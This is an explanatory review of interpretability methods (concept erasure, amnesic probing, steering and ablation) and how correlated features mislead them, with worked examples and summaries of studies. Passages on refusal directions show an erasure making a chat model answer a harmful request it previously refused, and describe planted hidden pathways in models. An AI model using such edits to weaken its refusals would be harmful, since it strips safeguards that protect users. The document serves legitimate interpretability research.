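Erasure is meant to guarantee that a feature is gone by changing the activations until no linear probe can predict the label better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, for categorical labels, this condition holds exactly when all categories have the same average activation. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets the condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. It also works for numerical labels if the probe minimises squared error.

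For a single numerical label, we can write LEACE in terms of s, the score of the best least-squares probe for that label:

h′ = h − (Cov(h, s) / Var(s)) × (s − s̄)

Apart from its mean, each number in the activation becomes its residual after controlling for the probe score.

Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, A and B, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The network reads only A and outputs it unchanged. To test whether the network uses B, a researcher erases B with LEACE.

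The best probe for B reads the second number, so s = B. The covariance of s is 0.9 with A and 1 with B. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.9B from the first number and B from the second, and the activation becomes (A − 0.9B, 0). The variance of the output falls from 1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, a loss of 81%, although the network never used B.

If the researcher sets only the second number to zero, the activation becomes (A, 0) and the output doesn't change. This ablation correctly shows that the output doesn't depend on the second number, but it doesn't fully erase B, because a probe can still predict 81% of the variance in B from A.

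The table compares four ways to remove B. The output has a variance of 1 before each change.

| Method | Activation afterwards | Mean squared change if the network reads only A | Mean squared change if it reads only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of B's own axis | (A, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| LEACE for B | (A − 0.9B, 0) | 0.81 | 1 |
| Ablation along the covariances with B | (0.55A − 0.50B, 0.45B − 0.50A) | 0.85 | 1.05 |
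| LEACE for the residual of B, controlling for A | (A, 0.9A) | 0 | 0.19 |

The LEACE values, 0.81 and 1, are the R² of B alone as a predictor of the output. This is true whenever the output is a linear function of the activation, because the mean squared change, as a share of the output's variance, then equals the squared correlation between the output and the probe score. In that case, the researcher could have calculated the result from her original data without intervening. Later layers in a real network are nonlinear, so she has to run the intervention, but it still removes everything B shares with A.

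In the third row, the researcher ablates the direction (0.9, 1), whose entries are each number's covariance with B. For a label with two categories, the equivalent direction is the difference between the two average activations. This method also hides B from linear probes, but it leaves only 6% of the variance in A's output. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing this direction is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean, unit variances and no correlations. Here the two methods differ because of the 0.9 correlation.

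The first row requires knowing B's own axis, which was easy here because the second number was exactly B. Suppose the second number were instead B plus unrelated noise with a variance of 0.25. The best linear probe for B would then put a weight of 0.51 on the first number and 0.43 on the second, because A helps to predict what the noise obscures. Ablating the probe's direction would therefore damage A. In a real activation, features rarely have numbers of their own, so the researcher has to estimate their directions from data in which A and B seldom differ.

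The intervention in the last row removes only the part of B that can't be predicted from A. The two outputs change by 0 and 0.19, which are B's unique contributions to them. This intervention requires labels for both A and B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops the equivalent method for yes-or-no labels. That method removes the differences associated with an attribute separately within each value of the task label.

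They also proved that a researcher can't achieve both kinds of erasure if the attribute and the task are associated. If the activations have the same average for both values of the attribute and still contain a linear signal about the task, some linear signal about the attribute must remain among cases with the same task label.

He and colleagues tested this on the task of detecting a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of images that showed a chest tube and 11% of those that didn't. They used LEACE to erase chest tubes from the activations of three image models. Tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier using the erased activations was worse at detecting tubes than a guess based only on the diagnosis, which would suggest that the erasure had worked. The conditional method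 recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost to LEACE, without revealing much more about tubes within each diagnosis.

Losing the shared variance isn't always a problem. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase language information from vectors representing summaries of Swiss court cases. This made it easier to find the same case in another language, except in one comparison where the search was already perfect. The goal was better search results, so it didn't matter whether the model had used the erased information. The paper warns, however, that erasure may also remove information that other tasks need.

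### Amnesic probing

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, the best-known test based on erasure. They removed a linguistic property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. One control removed the same number of random directions, to check whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. Another gave the model the correct labels for the erased property, to check whether performance recovered.

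They removed the property with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the classifier's directions from the activations, and repeats until new classifiers fail. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two methods that are more precise, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per category, based on the category averages. BERT's original accuracy was 94.1%. Each pair in the table gives its accuracy in per cent after removing the property, then after removing random directions.

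| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

INLP failed the first control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than INLP did. INLP removed up to 779 directions, while the other methods removed at most 45. Mean projection and LEACE passed for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels, accuracy after these two methods rose to about 97%, which is higher than the original accuracy. The labels therefore did more than replace what the erasure had removed.

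The erasure method also affects which layer of BERT appears to rely most on part of speech. Belrose and colleagues erased this information from one layer at a time and found the largest effect in layer 11 with LEACE but in layer 6 with INLP. They then erased it from every layer of several larger models. In LLaMA 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. They conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

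Neither control accounts for correlated features. Suppose A and B are two numbers among hundreds in an activation, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the network uses A but not B. Erasing B with LEACE removes 81% of A's variance, while removing a random direction hardly affects A, so the experiment passes the first control. It also passes the second, because when the researcher supplies B again, a readout that can learn to use it recovers A exactly by adding 0.9B to the remaining A − 0.9B. She then wrongly concludes that the network uses B. The LLaMA result has the same weakness, because part of speech correlates with the identity of the word, so erasing part of speech also removes some information about which word it is.

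### Why probes use correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, had already criticised amnesic probing on related grounds. Their main lemma covers the case where the concept and the main task are stored in separate dimensions of the activation and the concept's dimensions predict its label perfectly. They prove that a probe for the concept will often use the main task's dimensions too, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

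The proof assumes a probe that maximises its margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty also approaches this solution on perfectly separable data if training continues long enough. Suppose a chat model stores rude tone in one number and harm in another, and the training messages have these values:

| Message | Tone | Harm |
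|---|---|---|
| Rude, harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Very rude, harmless | 3 | −1 |
| Polite, harmless | −1 | −1 |
| Very polite, harmful | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only tone classifies all four messages correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights tone and harm equally also classifies them correctly, but its margin is (1 + 1) / √2 = 1.41, so training favors it. The lemma requires only that the main-task feature also separates the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary. In this example, those are the first and third messages, where harm and tone agree.

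If the developer removes the probe's direction, as in the first step of INLP, the harm number becomes (harm − tone) / 2. Suppose the model refuses only when this number is positive. For the rude, harmful message, the number falls from 1 to 0. For a very rude, harmful message with a tone of 3 and a harm of 1, it falls to −1, so the model now answers a request that it used to refuse. Its refusals now depend on tone, which they didn't before. Kumar and colleagues prove that later steps can't repair this damage, and that enough steps can destroy all the information in the activation.

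Kumar and colleagues found a problem with adversarial removal, which trains a network to do the main task while making a probe for the concept fail. If the task and concept labels agree in 80% of examples, the task feature alone lets the probe reach 80% accuracy. Perfect removal therefore doesn't reduce the probe to chance, and the probe's accuracy can't distinguish a representation without the concept from one that still contains it. They prove that a representation that keeps some of the concept can have the same probe accuracy as one that keeps none, but a larger margin on the main task, so training may favour it.

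The tests of INLP and adversarial removal used three real datasets and a synthetic one. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. The first classifiers were trained on examples with only one value of the concept, so they had no reason to use it, and correct removal should not have affected them. But INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, and two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy. Under amnesic probing, each drop would have counted as proof that the classifier used the concept. Adversarial removal reduced the contradiction classifier's dependence on negation without eliminating it, and made no significant difference for the tweets.

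Kumar and colleagues measured this dependence with a spuriousness score:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|

Both accuracies are measured only on examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. If a clean classifier gets 80% of these right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. The synthetic dataset also allowed direct edits to the concept in the text, and there the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of those edits. Like a factorial design, the score requires data in which the features do not always occur together.

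### How much of the criticism still applies

LEACE and mean projection avoid much of the damage from INLP because they calculate directions from averages and covariances rather than from a trained classifier. Klein's results suggest that training probes on data with uncorrelated features would partly solve the problem for probes too.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply to Kumar and colleagues, objecting that earlier critics tested only whether a model could be retrained to use a removed property, and tested only linear removal. The objection about retraining doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiments with INLP, which kept the task classifier frozen. The objection about linear removal is fairer, because Kumar and colleagues hadn't tested interventions that change a property's value instead of removing it.

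Canby and colleagues compared both kinds of intervention in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They intervened on the subject's number (singular or plural). Completeness measures how close the activation came to the intended value, and selectivity measures how well the intervention preserved the other noun's number. They measured both with separate probes trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were uncorrelated. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores. The results are for the last layer.

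| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of their boundaries. The large difference between their results supports the view that changing a value is more reliable than removing it. However, removal may have scored low on completeness partly because of how completeness was measured. English nouns are either singular or plural, so the probes were never trained on activations without grammatical number. The study also didn't include LEACE, and no method was reliable in every layer.

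Even AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 means that changing the subject's grammatical number also changed the probes' output for the other noun. Canby and colleagues deliberately trained the interventions on data that kept the natural correlation between the two nouns, as most researchers would have to.

More recent erasure methods try to limit this side effect. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, restrict each change to directions in which activations from natural inputs vary, on the theory that this better preserves other information. They tested it in 119 settings with text and images, and report the best results so far for erasure against nonlinear probes. Such methods can reduce unnecessary damage, but no method can hide B completely and leave A intact when A predicts B.

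## Where interventions also fail to separate features

Erasing one of two correlated features damages the other. Steering or ablating a single direction can avoid some of that damage but still mislead a researcher about which feature the network uses. The intervention may change several features at once, or the network may have a second feature with the same function.

### Steering one concept moves others

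In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested whether researchers can find and steer four concepts separately when two of them are correlated. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could set the correlation between the positive and science labels anywhere from 0 to 1 by changing how many sentences had both. The concepts were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

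Linear probes on the middle layer of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, did equally well until the correlation between two concepts' labels in the training data reached about 0.5, and then got worse. Performance was measured as the correlation between probe scores and true labels in the test sentences. Past tense and passive voice gave similar results, with a sharp drop at 0.9. A probe can learn to tell two concepts apart only from sentences where their labels disagree. For two yes-or-no labels that are each true half the time, these make up 25% of the sentences at a correlation of 0.5, 5% at 0.9 and none at 1.

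For the steering test, they used sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of directions from a large set, most of them inactive for any one input. For each concept value, such as past tense, they picked the direction whose strength correlated most with the label and set it to five times its maximum in the training data. Probes on the final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The results give two scores, both based on absolute changes:

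selectivity = change in the target value / sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts

independence = change in a value when steering its own direction / sum of its changes when steering the other concepts' directions

The table gives the averages for three types of autoencoder, with independence first and selectivity second.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
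|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the basic type) | 0.1 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest directions) | 0.1 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.67 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.1 | 0.42 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.30 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other concept values, so the average side effect is only about two-fifths as large as the intended effect. If steering moved every value equally, the score would be between 0.11 and 0.14.

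Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered six of the twelve averages and raised the other six. Correlation in the autoencoders' training data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the side effects. The language models themselves learned from ordinary text, where these concepts may already be correlated. Such strong steering may also disturb later layers in other ways.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two directions at once. If the sentiment direction alone raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2.0 and the science direction alone raises them by 0.5, then steering both should raise them by 2.5 if the effects are additive. The joint changes matched such sums with an R² of at least 0.98 in every condition. The directions hardly interacted, yet each still moved several concepts, so a lack of interaction is not evidence that two features are separate.

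The study measured these side effects as changes in probe scores and didn't systematically rate the text that the steered models wrote. On ordinary sentences, each final-layer probe was accurate for its own concept and performed at chance on the others. But steering at five times the natural maximum produces activations unlike those from ordinary sentences, so a sentiment probe may respond to them for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Linear probes may also explain part of the near-perfect additivity, because a linear probe adds up the changes that reach it.

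### Are steering vectors unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't determine which direction represents a trait. For a small steering strength α and a steering vector v,

change in output ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix of how sensitive each output number is to each number in the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the output (Jv₀ = 0), then v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. For example, if an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.20.

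The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish that real models have directions with no effect. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and only a few thousand columns, so it need not map any direction to zero. As evidence that such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions in any model, and changing a dimension along which activations rarely vary may still affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and lack of effect.

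Their experiments tested five traits, including formality and sentiment, in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed each steering vector as the average difference between activations for 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and used text classifiers to compare the outputs with and without the random vector. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treated outputs as equivalent when d was below 0.2.

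They also compared each steering vector with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the outputs differed only slightly (d = 0.19).

This comparison needs an unsteered baseline, and the paper doesn't give one for it. If neither vector changed the sentiment much, their effects would be similar for that reason alone. The alternative is less compatible with the idea that the output ignores most directions. Relative to the first vector, the second has a component of −0.54 along it and 0.84 at right angles to it. If both have the same length and the same effect e, and effects are linear, the right-angled direction must have an effect of

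(e + 0.54e) / 0.84 = 1.83e

so the output would be more sensitive to that direction than to the original steering vector.

The paper does include an unsteered baseline in a test on logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. Adding a vector perpendicular to the steering vector and of the same length changed the logits 54% to 84% as much as steering did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen, so the output clearly responded to the added vectors.

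Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the right-angled vector changed the output by only 0.47 to 0.73 times the difference between steering with the original vector and steering with a random one. But the difference between two equally long vectors at right angles is √2 times as long as either vector. A ratio of about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 is therefore expected even if the output is equally sensitive to every direction, and Qwen's ratios were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73.

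A small d also doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent. With 100 independent outputs per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so an estimate of 0.19 is compatible with true values from about −0.09 to 0.47. An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fall within a limit that is set in advance and is small compared with the effect of steering. The random vectors probably had little effect on the classifiers' ratings, since averages of 0.12 and 0.13 are close to what chance would produce. But in a later test with three kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to higher variance in the classifier scores, though higher variance would normally make d smaller, because d divides by the standard deviation.

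For correlated features, the main problem is a tone vector that contains some of the harm direction, because it could change refusals and make rude tone look influential. A direction that the output ignores can't do this. Adding random vectors doesn't test for the problem, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the harm direction. Ignored directions still give the developer a reason not to infer much from the angle between a steering vector and a probe's direction, since adding one to the steering vector would change that angle without changing the model's behaviour.

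### Detecting, steering and silencing

A direction can also pass a steering test when the network doesn't rely on it. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 used the same directions to detect a behaviour, steer it and suppress it by ablation. It covered four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In Gemma-2, a direction calculated from average activations both detected and steered refusal, but ablating it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it. When the direction was recalculated after removing the main direction of variation within each class, ablating it lowered the rate by 17 points. The first direction had probably picked up a correlated property, such as formality or sentence length.

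The proposed procedure keeps the original direction if its cosine with the corrected one is at least 0.80, and uses the corrected one otherwise. The chosen direction is then accepted or rejected based on the ablation test. This procedure gave the right answer in all 22 cases, but the threshold was chosen using the same cases, so it may not work for other models or behaviours. An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may have compensated for the removed direction.

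### When either feature is enough

Suppose a chat model refuses a request if it represents the request as harmful or as illegal. A developer tests the model with a request that is both.

| Features ablated | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Harm | Yes |
| Illegality | Yes |
| Both | No |

If she ablates one feature at a time, she will conclude that neither matters. Ablating both shows that together they account for the refusal.

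Ablating one feature does affect messages that have only that feature, but such messages are rare when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose each feature is present in half of all messages and their correlation is 0.9. Then 2.5% of messages are harmful but not illegal, and another 2.5% are illegal but not harmful. Ablating either feature alone stops refusals for only 2.5% of messages, while ablating both stops them for 52.5%. The remaining 47.5 percentage points come from messages with both features. They are like shared variance, and the developer would again need a rule, such as Shapley averaging, to divide them between the features.

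Ablating features separately can also overstate their joint effect. If the model refuses only when a message is both harmful and illegal, ablating either feature stops every refusal, so the two separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that for all 20 pairs of related features in a network trained on gene activity, ablating both had less effect than the sum of the separate effects.

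Researchers have studied redundancy in language models most closely in GPT-2 small, an older model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, normally write this name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

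Gong and colleagues prove that a backup component can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one as long as the main component is working. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. Their method therefore ablates the main heads first, then ranks each remaining head by how much the effect of ablating it has grown. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

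The developer could do the same with features by ablating harm first and then measuring the effect of ablating tone. Like R², this effect can differ greatly depending on whether the other feature is still there. But she has to know which feature to ablate first, and she can't try every combination if there are many.

### How later layers compensate

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for an ablation. These components may just be applying their usual computation to changed inputs, although the term suggests that they react to the damage. In an invented example, a group of main heads contributes 3.0 to the model's preference for the correct answer and a group of later heads contributes −0.4, for a total of 2.6. After the developer ablates the main heads, the later heads contribute 2.3, so the total falls by only 0.3.

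The later heads might switch on when the main signal disappears, or their contribution might always be 2.3 − 2.7λ, where λ is the share of the main signal that is present. Both explanations fit a contribution of −0.4 in the intact model and 2.3 after a full ablation, so a full ablation can't distinguish them. Removing half of the signal could, because the formula predicts a contribution of 0.95, whereas heads that switch on might still contribute −0.4.

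In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test on four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to several values between those for a true statement and its false counterpart, and measured how later components' contributions changed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a statistically reliable linear response. As the main signal weakened, the contribution increased in 52 of these and decreased in 16. Lines fitted to three values predicted the contributions at intermediate values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

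They conclude that compensation is a "counterweight" already active in the intact model. Within the range they tested, the evidence supports a gradual response better than a sudden switch. But they chose the 81 components for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not apply to other components. In the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same linear pattern, so the others may work differently.

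Compensation also seems to depend on what the researcher removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared block ablations in a vision model with changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. The amount of compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change.

A standard ablation can remove very different amounts of signal from different features. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the distinction between them. Setting it to 0 moves it below the value for the false statement, so it signals falsehood more strongly than the false statement itself does. If the developer sets both harm and tone to zero, she may remove one signal and reverse the other, which makes their effects hard to compare.

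### Activations the network never computes

Interventions can test combinations of features that are missing from the data. But a real network learned to process only the combinations in its training data, so its response to others may reveal little about how it normally works.

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The developer takes an activation where both are 1 and changes the second to −1. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the difference between the features has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.45, so a difference of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the average. If the features are normally distributed, fewer than one natural input in 100,000 has a difference that large.

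*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common types of intervention produce activations outside the natural range. This can be harmless. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a feature is positive or negative, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect on the output, even if a value of 1 never normally occurs with the rest of the activation.

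It can also give the right output for the wrong reason. In a small circuit that Grant and colleagues constructed, a unit computes

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is silent for every natural activation, including (1, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class B. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The circuit now classifies the activation as A, but only because of a unit that plays no part in recognising class A naturally. A researcher who looked only at the output would think she had found the normal mechanism.

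### How often does this mislead?

The circuit shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common in language models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied the problem by adding hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour didn't change. Switching them off showed which interventions had worked only because of them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

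Measuring the edited activations' distance from natural ones didn't identify these false successes. In the pronoun task, a randomly chosen false success was farther from the nearest natural activation than a randomly chosen genuine success only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while genuine successes often require larger changes.

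Methods that search for an effective direction were especially vulnerable. One such method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until swapping its value between inputs gives the desired answer. For three of the four kinds of hidden pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes in the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathway. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98% to under 5%. But when the search couldn't use the directions that normally carry the information, almost all of its remaining successes in that task were still false.

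The results were more reassuring for models without planted pathways. Liu and Chen repeated each successful intervention while keeping every later neuron within its natural range for the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most prominent directions, where about 30% of successes in the "is" or "are" task depended on such activity. Liu and Chen can't confirm that these successes were false because the true pathway isn't known.

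They also tested this check on the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of false successes when individual neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. This is a serious gap for correlated features, because if the developer lowers tone and leaves harm high, each value may be normal and only the combination new. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore weak evidence that such an edit is safe to interpret.
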